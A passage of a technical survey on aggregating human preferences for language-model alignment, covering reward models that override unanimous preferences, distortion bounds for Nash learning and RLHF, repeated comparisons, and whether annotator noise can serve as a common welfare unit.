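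Their counterexample has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Response A has a detail of 2 and a warmth of 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. Two-thirds of the annotators value the two features equally and so rank the responses A, B, C. The rest dislike detail, do not care about warmth, and rank them C, B, A. The Bradley-Terry scores for A, B and C are then 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The only weights that produce these scores are 0.47 for detail and 0 for warmth.

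Now take a response D that is slightly less detailed than C and slightly warmer, with a detail of −0.1 and a warmth of 0.2. Both groups prefer D to C, the first for its warmth and the second for its brevity. But the reward model ignores warmth, so it gives D a score of about −0.05 and ranks it below C. Including such responses in the training data doesn't necessarily help. Ge and colleagues add slightly altered copies of all three original responses and show that, if the alterations are small enough, the fitted weights hardly move. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report an incorrect value in the proof, which they say can be corrected without affecting the result.)

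Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why a fitted reward model can contradict a preference that all annotators share. Large weights produce confident predictions, which increase the loss on pairs where annotators disagree, so disagreement limits the overall size of the weights. Within that limit, the fit gives weight mainly to differences that are large or common in the data, and the difference between C and D is small. They prove that more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, can also violate unanimity. They show that weighted sums do respect unanimity under idealized conditions, in which the compared responses differ equally in every direction and by equal amounts.

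Majority labels do not fix the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can violate unanimity. They design another rule that guarantees unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, skipping a response whenever placing it next would contradict a unanimous preference or create a ranking that no weighted sum could produce.

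These results show what can happen, but not how often large reward models override a unanimous preference. Unanimity is also rare among many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a response could then be worse on every principle and still score higher. Nasipuri and colleagues tested a method that penalizes violations of both unanimous and majority preferences. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, it produced 16% fewer total violations than a Bradley-Terry fit using the same features. Nasipuri and colleagues can satisfy every unanimous preference by adding a separate correction to each response's score, but the corrections cover only responses in the training data.

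## Whether comparisons can reveal average utility

A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to many annotators ranks responses by Borda score, so it can put the response with the lowest average utility first. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can reliably tell which of two responses has the higher average utility, however many people take part, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. This is true even if every annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same known noise scale β, which already treats a unit of preference strength as the same size for everyone.

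### Two populations that produce the same data

Suppose annotators compare two answers, *y* and *z*, and we measure utility in units that make β equal to 1. In the first population, 30% of people prefer *y* by 4 and 70% prefer *z* by 1, so the average utility of *y* is higher by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. People who prefer *y* pick it 98.2% of the time, and people who prefer *z* pick *y* 26.9% of the time, so *y* wins 48.3% of all comparisons.

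In the second population, everyone prefers *z* by about 0.07. Each person picks *y* 48.3% of the time, so *y* again wins 48.3% of comparisons. If each person gives one label, both datasets consist of independent draws with a 48.3% chance of *y*, and more labels would only measure that percentage more precisely. Whichever option a method chooses, it will be wrong about one population, the first if it chooses *z* and the second if it chooses *y*.

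Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every link function that is not a straight line. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for any continuous model of choice, given at least two responses and two types of annotator. One of their proofs uses a robust version of Arrow's theorem, even though every annotator has real-valued utilities and the noise in their choices reveals something about those utilities.

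### Averaging a curved link function

As in the summary-length example, the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so in the first population a preference four times as strong counts only about twice as much per person. The data show the average of people's choice rates, which is not the choice rate of a person with average preferences. Someone who preferred *y* by 0.5 would pick it 62.2% of the time.

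Shirali and colleagues use a standard approximation to show what causes the gap. Let *m* be the average utility difference, *V* the variance of that difference across people, and σ the logistic function. Then

win rate ≈ σ(*m*) + ½σ″(*m*)*V*,

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. It is negative when *m* is positive, so disagreement lowers the win rate of the response that leads on average. In the first population *V* is 5.25, and the correction is about −15.1 percentage points. This gives a predicted win rate of 47.1%, close to the true 48.3%. Labels from anonymous annotators who each answer once don't reveal *V*, so they cannot supply the correction.

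The correction is negligible when differences are small, because the curve is almost straight near zero. In the table, the first population's utilities stay fixed and only the amount of noise changes.

| Noise scale β | First group picks *y* | Second group picks *y* | Overall win rate of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 47.5% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 26.9% | 48.3% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 30.0% |

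When β is 0.1, the win rate is almost exactly linear in the average lead, exceeding 50% by a fortieth of it, and *y* comes out ahead. When β is 10, the win rate is the share of people who prefer *y*. The result switches from *y* to *z* as β rises past about 0.85. Noisier annotators therefore make the problem milder, but a developer then needs many more labels to distinguish a win rate of 51.2% from an even split.

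Comparisons can also rank two responses correctly by average utility if people's utility differences between them are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person whose difference is well above the average, another's is equally far below it, so the response with the higher average utility wins more than half of the comparisons, however curved the link is. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues relies on a symmetry assumption. The first population is asymmetric, with a minority that cares a lot and a majority that cares a little, which is the case in which people want preference intensity to make a difference.

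### How much average utility a method can lose

Even if no method always finds the best response, we can measure how bad a method's mistakes can be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a measure called distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it can achieve as little as half of that.

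They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, so β now measures how consistently people choose when the whole range is at stake. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is close to 1 for small β and close to β/2 for large β.

| β | How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee |
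|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The proof builds a population in which each response has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. Take β = 5, and suppose that 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for everything else. The other 97.5% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.01 for everything else. The small group nearly always picks A, while the large group picks it 48.75% of the time, so with the group sizes balanced exactly, A wins half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the remaining responses, so those comparisons split evenly too. The data therefore can't be used to identify A, and a method that has to guess among many responses will almost always miss it. But A's average utility is about 0.025, compared with just under 0.01 for each of the others.

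Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that choosing each pair based on earlier answers does not improve the worst case, because every pair in this population gives the same even split.

Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when the loss is small. In the example, the method loses only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on the zero point, which comparisons don't reveal. If we added 1 to all of these utilities, everyone would choose as before, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to less than 1.02. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions than for predicting how satisfied users will be.

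The bound is more favorable than older results. If annotators are perfectly consistent, their comparisons contain only rankings, and Gölz and colleagues report that the best possible guarantee then gets worse as the number of responses grows, even for methods that choose at random and with normalized utilities. Borda counting has no finite guarantee in that setting. With noisy annotators, the best guarantee depends on β and not on the number of responses. Averaging noisy choices preserves some of their information about intensity.

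### Nash learning and RLHF

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion. It treats the choice of a policy as a game in which two players each pick a policy, rather than fitting scores to responses. Each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers that player's response. The method looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. Because both players face the same game, this policy wins at least half the time against any other.

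If one response beats every other by a majority, the solution is always to give that response. If the majorities form a cycle, the solution is a mixture of responses, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. In Mishra's cycle, where the majorities are 55%, 75% and 70%, the Nash policy gives output 1 50% of the time, output 2 40% of the time and output 3 10% of the time. Any single output wins half of its comparisons against this mixture. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so developers approximate the solution by training the model against its own earlier versions, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

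Nash learning does not solve the problem of the two populations. It would choose *z* in both, and so get the first one wrong. But its errors are limited, and the reason is again the shape of the logistic curve. With β = 5, the curve's steepest slope is 1.25, and its average slope over the full range of utilities is 0.493. For any person and any two responses *x* and *x*′, it follows that

P(*x* over *x*′) − ½ ≤ 1.25*u*(*x*) − 0.493*u*(*x*′).

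The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so we can average both sides over people and over the responses that two policies produce. Let *x* come from the Nash policy and *x*′ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the Nash policy's. This upper bound equals the lower bound for β = 5, and the two bounds match for every β.

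RLHF has weaker guarantees than Nash learning. When the policy may move any distance from the reference model (the model before this stage of training), RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then at most the square of the best possible distortion, or 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, the distortion is at least about β, which is twice that of Nash learning.

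The guarantee gets much worse when the policy has to stay close to the reference model, as it does in practice. The next example uses β = 5 and is modeled on their proof.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A policy that gives C would serve everyone well except the 3%. But suppose the reference model almost never produces C and the limit prevents the policy from changing that, so the real choice is between A and B. A's average utility is more than six times B's, and A wins 71% of their direct comparisons. Suppose also that the training data contain C 200 times as often as A or B. Nearly every comparison involving A or B is then against C, and B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C while A wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore gives B the higher score, and RLHF chooses B. Nash learning would choose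 A, because it compares policies only with alternatives that the limit allows.

This kind of loss can grow exponentially with β. When β is 10, a minority of one in 5,000 can make RLHF choose a response that is 500 times worse on average, but only if C appears more than 20,000 times as often as the others. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, Gölz and colleagues find no upper limit on RLHF's distortion.

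Such cases depend on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference model produces, but many developers draw both from similar models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when both sets of responses come from the same distribution. Haghtalab's follow-up with Oko, Ulichney and Bao (2026), which Halpern and colleagues cite, is subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. The case for Nash learning is therefore strongest where a developer reuses comparison data from a quite different model.

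Worst-case populations may also be rare. Brodkey and colleagues study policies that can respond differently to different groups of users, for example based on account settings. Their method gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite response, and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Both are mild losses, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among chatbot answers.

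### Asking the same person again

The two populations at the start look identical only because each person answers once. If everyone compared *y* with *z* twice, people in the first population would repeat their answer 71% of the time, and people in the second only 50%. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate the variance *V*, then add the missing correction to the training objective. All the developer needs to know about the annotators is which labels came from the same person.

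Even two answers from each person are not enough in general. Suppose that in a third population, half the people prefer *y* by 1.45 and half prefer *z* by 1.69, so *z* leads by 0.12 on average. As in the first population, where *y* leads by 0.5, *y* wins 48.3% of comparisons and people repeat their answer 71% of the time. A third answer would distinguish the two populations, since 29.8% of people would pick *y* three times in the first and 26.7% in the third. But other populations give identical data even with three answers, and the same problem arises with every larger number of answers.

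Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many judgments are needed to rank language models by average utility across contexts, where a context is one user with one task. Let *p* be the probability that a user picks model A over model B in a given context. If each user makes *d* judgments, the data reveal the population averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*d*. The utility difference is (1/β)log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which no polynomial in *p* matches exactly, so two populations can have the same *d* averages but opposite rankings by average utility. The number of judgments per context has to grow in proportion to log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect.

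One obvious method is to estimate each user's utility difference from that user's own choices, limit the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and average the results. This takes far more judgments per context because limiting the estimates can bias them. If a user's true difference is 1, for example, the limit cuts off errors that make the estimate too high but not errors that make it too low, so the estimate is too low on average. Adding users does not remove this bias. The bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgments per context, so the method needs about 1/gap² of them. For a gap of 0.01, that is 10,000, whereas log(1/gap) is less than 5, though both figures leave out constant factors.

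Aiyer and Shao avoid the bias with a simple formula. If A wins *w* of *d* judgments in a context, they estimate the utility difference as

(1/β)(*H*_*w* − *H*_(*d*−*w*)),

where *H*_*k* is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, and *H*₀ is 0. With β = 1, four wins out of five give an estimate of 1.08. Five out of five give 2.28, whereas the usual log-odds estimate would be infinite. The formula works because the true difference equals an infinite series,

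(1/β)[(*p* − (1 − *p*)) + (*p*² − (1 − *p*)²)/2 + (*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³)/3 + …],

and the expected value of the estimate is exactly the first *d* terms. The terms left out shrink exponentially as *d* grows. With a single judgment, the estimate is just 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so averaging it reproduces the ordinary win rate.

In the first population, the formula's expected estimate of *y*'s average lead changes as follows.

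| Judgments per person | Expected estimate of *y*'s lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.27 |
| No limit | 0.5 |

With five or more judgments, the estimate has the right sign, but it approaches the true value slowly. People who pick *y* 98.2% of the time rarely choose anything else, so a few judgments cannot show whether they prefer it strongly or very strongly. The number of judgments needed therefore depends heavily on β, though the logarithm hides this. Aiyer and Shao's bound on the formula's bias falls below 0.01 after 12 judgments per context when β is 1, but only after about 400 when β is 5. Their lower bound does not rule out a method that needs fewer.

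A developer can also reduce the average number of judgments needed by choosing at random how many to collect for each context, usually only a few. Later terms of the series then appear rarely, so the developer gives them more weight to compensate. In one simulation, this method took between 1 and 2.24 judgments per context on average, although a few contexts still needed many more.

All of this assumes that a user's repeated judgments are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably give it again. The repeats would add no information about intensity, but the formula would count the consistency as a strong preference. Spacing the questions out or rewording the responses might help, but rewording could also change what the person is judging.

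Existing data fall far short of these requirements. Aiyer and Shao point out that the January 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average. A user's votes may also concern different tasks and different pairs of models. Arena ranks models with a single Bradley-Terry fit, so Gölz and colleagues' results apply to its leaderboard too, and the top model may not have the highest average utility.

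More votes per user would help only if the ranking method keeps track of who cast them and can overrule majorities. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with many comparisons per person, their lower bound holds for any method that gives little or no probability to a response that loses to every other by majority. Most voting rules that theorists recommend work this way. But in the first population, *y* loses to every other response by majority, and choosing it is the only way to maximize average utility.

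### Different questions instead of repeated ones

A developer can also ask each person about different pairs, if a model of preferences connects the answers. Halpern and colleagues describe two papers that do this, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis and by Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik. Both assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response, so a person's choices on any pair depend on the same few weights. Under further conditions that Halpern and colleagues call mild, two comparisons per person, but not one, are enough to determine how the weights are distributed across the population. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly concludes from the first paper that comparisons alone can be insufficient when groups differ in ways the developer does not observe.

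Knowing the whole distribution is useful for more than averages. An even split on one pair could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as a question to settle before choosing an objective, because forcing people to pick a side can hide indifference. If choices are the only evidence, Halpern and colleagues go too far in concluding that two comparisons per person would let a developer optimize any measure of social welfare, including egalitarian ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. Maximin also needs utility levels, and the product of utilities needs a zero point. In these models, both the levels and the zero point come from a convention about how to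 write the weighted sum.

If the developer knows each annotator's type, panels can be used to calculate the average lead exactly. Suppose the first population's two groups send three and seven members to each panel of ten, and everyone compares *y* with *z* independently. Among panels that agree unanimously, the odds of *y* over *z* are e^(3 × 4 − 7 × 1), or about 148 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 5, and dividing by ten gives the true average lead of 0.5. However, only about one panel in 10,000 would agree, so almost all the comparisons would be discarded. Shirali and colleagues study a broad class of methods that train the policy directly on labels. They prove that with more than three types, any such method that is sure to find the best policy must discard every case of disagreement.

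The researchers tested the approach by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on anonymous labels. As a less wasteful alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

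Another option is to show each person three responses and ask for the best. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that the utilities of different responses follow a joint normal distribution across the population. They prove that pairwise choices cannot determine the averages and correlations of this distribution, but best-of-three choices can, apart from an arbitrary zero and one overall scale. Suppose three responses have the same average utility, so people split evenly between any two of them. If people's utilities for the three are unrelated and equally variable, each response wins a third of the three-way choices. If the first two are near-duplicates that people like or dislike together, the third wins about half.

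This result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Because that distribution is symmetric, the response with the higher average utility always wins a majority, so pairwise comparisons already give the correct order. Best-of-three choices also reveal the sizes of the differences. The assumption rules out majority cycles and populations like the first one, where a committed minority outweighs a mild majority. The choices themselves don't establish a common unit, so only the assumed shape of the distribution determines how much each person's preferences count in the average.

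## Choice noise as a common unit between annotators

The methods for recovering average utility assume that every annotator has the same noise scale, β. Suppose instead that each annotator *i* has their own, β*ᵢ*. The probability that annotator *i* picks response *x* over response *y* is then

P*ᵢ*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*ᵢ*[*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)])).

Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β*ᵢ* and the utility difference. If we multiply all of one annotator's utilities by a positive number *c* and divide that annotator's β by *c*, every choice probability stays the same. Asking people the same question many times helped when everyone shared a known β, but here we could not tell how large one person's unit of utility is compared with another's even with unlimited labels from every annotator on every pair.

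### One disagreement, several totals

Suppose annotator K picks *x* over *y* 95% of the time, and annotator M picks *y* over *x* 70% of the time. The differences in Bradley-Terry strength are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for K and log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 for M. Dividing each difference by the annotator's β gives a utility difference. Every row of the table fits both choice rates exactly.

| K's β | M's β | K's gain from *x* over *y* | M's gain from *y* over *x* | Higher total |
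|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.94 | 0.85 | *x* |
| 4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | *y* |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.94 | 3.39 | *y* |

If K and M choose with equal noise, *x* wins easily, but *y* wins once K is more than about 3.5 times as consistent as M. K might be that much more consistent for reasons unrelated to the stakes, such as reading each response twice while M labels at the end of a long shift. K's choices among other responses can't show whether this is the case, because they reveal only the relative sizes of K's own preferences.

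A developer who adds up the strengths is still assuming something about how people's utilities compare, because the total is the sum of β*ᵢu*ᵢ, which in the second row gives K's utilities four times the weight of M's. Assuming one β for everybody therefore means treating a unit of noise as the same amount of welfare in every person. Each annotator's choices supply cardinal information about that annotator's utilities, but no way to compare them with anyone else's. Assuming a shared β adds the unit comparability that utilitarian aggregation needs.

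The problem is easy to miss because comparisons look clear. Goldberger and Rudi observe that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, whereas a pairwise comparison is unambiguous. This is true of which response the evaluator prefers, but how much the preference matters is as ambiguous as a thumbs-up.

### Counting just-noticeable differences

Some economists have defended equal noise units as an ethical principle. A just-noticeable difference, or jnd, is the smallest difference that a person detects with a fixed probability, typically 75% in psychological experiments. Francis Edgeworth proposed using it as the unit of welfare in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz made a related proposal in 1952. They assumed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of preference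 levels, and they counted a step between adjacent levels as equally important for everyone.

In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the better response 75% of the time when the two responses' strengths differ by 1.10, so one jnd equals 1.10/β*ᵢ* units of utility. Measuring everyone's utility in jnds is the same as giving everyone the same β. K's preference for *x* is then about 2.7 jnds, and M's preference for *y* is about 0.8.

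Yew-Kwang Ng derived a sum of jnds in 1975 from an axiom about majorities. The axiom, as Ng explains in a later commentary, requires society to prefer one option to another if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. (He adds a small proviso for odd numbers of people.) Suppose one of two people gains slightly more than a jnd while the other loses exactly one, which is too little to notice. The first person prefers the change and nobody opposes it, so society must prefer it too. The same holds with the roles reversed. If tiny changes in utility never cause jumps in the social ranking, a gain of one jnd to either person must exactly offset a loss of one jnd to the other. Repeating such exchanges gives the sum.

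Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive the sum of utilities without counting how many people favor each option. They start from a model by Luce in which a person prefers one option to another only if the utility difference exceeds a threshold δ*ᵢ*. Luce's example was sugar in coffee: nobody can taste one extra grain, but enough extra grains change the taste. Multiplying a person's utilities and threshold by the same number changes none of their choices, so Argenziano and Gilboa set every threshold to 1. K and M have the same freedom to rescale, with β*ᵢ* in the place of 1/δ*ᵢ*. The rescaling becomes a judgment about welfare only when society counts the resulting units equally, and Argenziano and Gilboa introduce a separate axiom for that step.

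Under the Consistency axiom, society must prefer a change to one person's consumption, with everyone else's held fixed, if and only if that person does. Society has its own threshold, δ₀. A change worth slightly more than δ*ᵢ* to person *i* must therefore raise social utility by more than δ₀, while a change worth δ*ᵢ* or less must not. So one just-noticeable difference (jnd) for any person equals one jnd for society, and person *i*'s utility gets a weight of δ₀/δ*ᵢ*. The formula compares allocations that are a whole number of jnds apart for each person.

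The equal treatment comes from the half of the axiom that forbids society from being more sensitive than the person affected. Argenziano and Gilboa show that without this half, society could multiply anyone's weight by any number above 1, or use a rule that is not a sum at all. This half is hard to accept when people can't perceive differences that matter, since society would have to be indifferent between a safe dose and a lethal one if the person affected couldn't tell them apart.

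Ng points out that his unweighted sum of utilities gives the same results as Argenziano and Gilboa's weighted sum. He measures utility in just-noticeable differences (jnds) from the start, whereas they allow arbitrary units and divide by the jnd afterwards. They also object to his axiom because it lets society impose losses on people who won't notice, which feels like deception. Ng replies that the same transfers count as improvements under their own result.

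More importantly for AI feedback, Consistency assumes that people care only about their own consumption and that nothing shared by everyone changes. A chatbot's policy is usually shared, so a developer can rarely change what K gets without affecting M. Ng suggests holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their consumption. This version covers shared options, but he accepts that choices alone are no longer enough.

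The choice of threshold also causes problems. At 75%, M counts as indifferent between *x* and *y*, although M picks *y* 70% of the time. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest imposing the axiom at every threshold from 50% upward, which would make the scale finer. But if people's errors have different distributions, different thresholds can require different weights. If K's noise is logistic and M's is uniform, raising the threshold from 75% to 99% multiplies the utility difference needed to reach it by 4.2 for K and only 2.0 for M. K's weight relative to M's therefore falls by about half, so no single pair of weights satisfies the axiom at both thresholds.

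### Whether sensitive people have more at stake

Arrow objected to this family of proposals on the grounds that the ability to make fine distinctions is not a capacity for greater welfare. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a case in which a connoisseur and a layperson are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many more just-noticeable differences between the bottles than the layperson does, so maximizing the sum gives the connoisseur the better bottle.

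Their reply is that tastes change. In a two-period model, drinking good wine in the first period makes a person more sensitive to it in the second. Maximizing jnds over both periods can then mean giving the layperson some good wine early, so that society later has two "jnd-producing engines" instead of one. This explains part of our discomfort, because the connoisseur's palate may be a product of wealth. But the reply helps only people who can learn. Someone whose palate never improves still gets the ordinary bottle because they are poor at telling wines apart.

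The better defense is that sensitivity often follows need. Argenziano and Gilboa note that a disabled driver may notice every extra hundred meters from a parking space, while another driver does not. They also argue that a person who can afford almost no food notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day is unlikely to notice one dollar more. In these cases, jnds agree with widely shared judgments about who should get a parking space or pay more tax, without anyone having to build those judgments in.

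In these cases, people such as the driver notice the burden itself, which may not be true when annotators compare text. An annotator can notice many things about a response that have little to do with its benefit. Suppose an editor and a benefits claimant compare two explanations of how to appeal a rejected claim. The editor consistently picks the better-written one. The claimant, whose income depends on the appeal, finds both confusing and chooses almost at random. Counting just-noticeable differences would give the editor more influence over the answer.

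A defender of Ng's approach could resist this example, because Edgeworth's unit is a perceivable increment of pleasure, and a person can detect a difference in style without feeling any more pleasure. On that view, we should count the steps of happiness each person can distinguish. This is a more plausible measure of welfare, but choice rates don't isolate it. M may have chosen *x* 30% of the time because of a small difference in happiness, haste, or uncertainty about which response is accurate, and any of these would lower the fitted strength.

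### Consistency as reliability

Researchers who aggregate judgments from many annotators often put the same parameter in the same place and read it as a measure of skill. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, model the probability that annotator *i* ranks *x* above *y* as

*F*(γ*ᵢ*[*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)]),

where *F* can be the logistic function and γ*ᵢ* is the annotator's precision. The only other change from the formula for K and M is that *s* has no subscript, because all annotators share one set of scores. One of their examples is couriers who judge how difficult delivery routes are. Xie and colleagues attribute disagreement among the couriers to differences in expertise, not in subjective preference. There is a real workload to estimate, although measuring it with wearable sensors on every route would be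 impractical.

Shared scores make the slopes identifiable up to a common factor. Suppose K and M both prefer *x* to a third response *z*, K 95% of the time and M 70%. If the difference in score is the same for both, K's slope must be about 3.5 times M's. With one β for everyone, we would instead infer from the same choices that K's preference is about 3.5 times as strong. We can no longer rescale K's utilities alone, since K and M share the same scores. We can still multiply all the scores by *c* and divide all the slopes by *c*, so Xie and colleagues suggest fixing the scale by requiring the slopes to average 1.

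A developer can test part of this assumption by comparing K and M on more pairs. If they share the same scores, K's log-odds should be 3.5 times M's on every pair, so a different ratio on another pair would be evidence against the assumption. A constant ratio would not confirm that their scores are the same, because M might rank everything as K does, with the same relative gaps, but care less about all of it.

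In the original disagreement, K favors *x* and M favors *y*, which is impossible with shared scores if both slopes are positive. If we fitted the model to that pair alone, with the same number of labels from each annotator, it would match K's choices and push M's slope toward zero, making M's choices look random.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) explicitly ties a rater's influence to agreement with other raters. In its model, a rater follows shared Bradley-Terry scores with probability *q* and guesses at random otherwise. The fitting procedure repeatedly estimates the probability that each choice is a real judgment rather than a guess, and uses that probability as the choice's weight. If a rater's *q* is 0.8, a choice that the current scores make 90% likely gets a weight of 0.88, while a 10% likely choice gets 0.44. The procedure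 then uses these weights to update the rater's *q*. A rater who always sides with the minority therefore loses influence, however consistent that rater's choices are.

This procedure is reasonable when there is a common standard. Aczel and colleagues apply it to judgments of compressed images, among other data. One of their datasets includes a subset of raters who passed checks of color vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, and a person who fails such a check is a worse judge of image quality. Xie and colleagues prove that, if annotators share the same scores but differ in precision, modeling those differences gives more precise estimates in large samples than assuming everyone is equally reliable.

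Researchers can model each answer with a single shared score even when they regard disagreement as legitimate. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had eight psychiatric clinicians rate possible answers to deliberately ambiguous questions about triage and documentation. They converted the ratings into comparisons and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a slope and an offset for each clinician. They assume that most of the variation is legitimate, since some experts accept more answers than others. But their model still gives each answer a single score. It can represent strict and lenient clinicians, but it can represent a clinician with different values only through an unusual slope or offset.

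| Assumption | What K's greater consistency means | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Different values, equal noise | K has more at stake | Consistent annotators |
| Shared values, different noise | K is a better judge | Consistent annotators who agree with the others |
| Different values, different noise | K may be careful, have more at stake, or both | Depends on the β that the developer assigns to each annotator |

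The first two assumptions both favor K, for incompatible reasons. Suppose the developer learns from another source that K is four times as consistent as M. If both annotators are estimating the same quantity, each of K's labels contains more information and should count for more. But if they have different values, the developer should divide K's strength by four before adding it to M's, which reduces K's influence. A developer who adjusts for annotator quality therefore needs to decide first whether the annotators are answering a factual question or expressing what they want.

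### The argument that only weighted sums are well defined

Shirali and colleagues' proof that only weighted sums are well defined seems to need no ethical premise. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, so a rule for combining the types' rewards should rank responses the same way whatever constants we add. Otherwise, the best policy would depend on constants that the data don't determine.

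Let *r* be the list of rewards that the types assign to a response, *c* a list of constants and *f* the rule. Shirali and colleagues infer that the change in *f* between two responses can depend only on the differences in their rewards:

*f*(*r*₂ + *c*) − *f*(*r*₁ + *c*) = ψ(*r*₂ − *r*₁).

Setting *c* = −*r*₁ shows that *f*(*r*) = *f*(0) + ψ(*r*). Substituting this back gives ψ(*r* + Δ) = ψ(*r*) + ψ(Δ). The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums, so the rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. (Strictly, the requirement on rankings allows any rule that orders responses as a weighted sum does, such as the exponential of a sum.) The requirement excludes maximin and the product of utilities. Shirali and colleagues choose the plain average from the remaining rules, arguing that unequal weights would require a strong justification.

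The proof varies each type's constant but doesn't need to vary its scale, because every type's choice probabilities come from applying the same link function directly to differences in reward, with no separate β for each type. The proof therefore assumes unit comparability from the start, and weighted sums were already the permitted rules under that assumption.

If each type can have its own β, the same requirement also rules out the average. Suppose K and M are two equally common types. The average ranks *x* above *y* when their β values are equal and *y* above *x* when K's is four times M's, even though the choices are identical in both cases. Any other positive weights have the same problem, because *x* wins when K's β is small enough and *y* wins when it is large enough. A weighted sum with no negative weights ranks responses the same way in every case only if it gives all the weight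 to one type or no weight to any, as Sen's theorem predicts for separate cardinal scales.

One of Shirali and colleagues' examples shows how the unit can change which response wins. A type that makes up 90% of the population prefers the second of two responses by 0.5. The other 10% find that response offensive and prefer the first by 10.5. The average favors the first response, because the minority contributes 1.05 to it and the majority contributes only 0.45 to the second. But suppose the minority's β is 2.5 times the majority's, perhaps because people who object on principle rarely waver. The minority then prefers the first response by only 4.2, its contribution falls to 0.42, and the average favors the offensive response, even though nobody's choices have changed.

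Shirali and colleagues' result gives a developer who has already accepted a common unit a reason to prefer the average to maximin, because comparisons don't determine a common zero, but it can't provide the unit itself. When noise differs between people, giving equal weight to rewards measured in units of noise weights people's utilities unequally, so the plain average needs the same kind of justification that Shirali and colleagues ask of its rivals.

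## Rescaling each annotator's utilities

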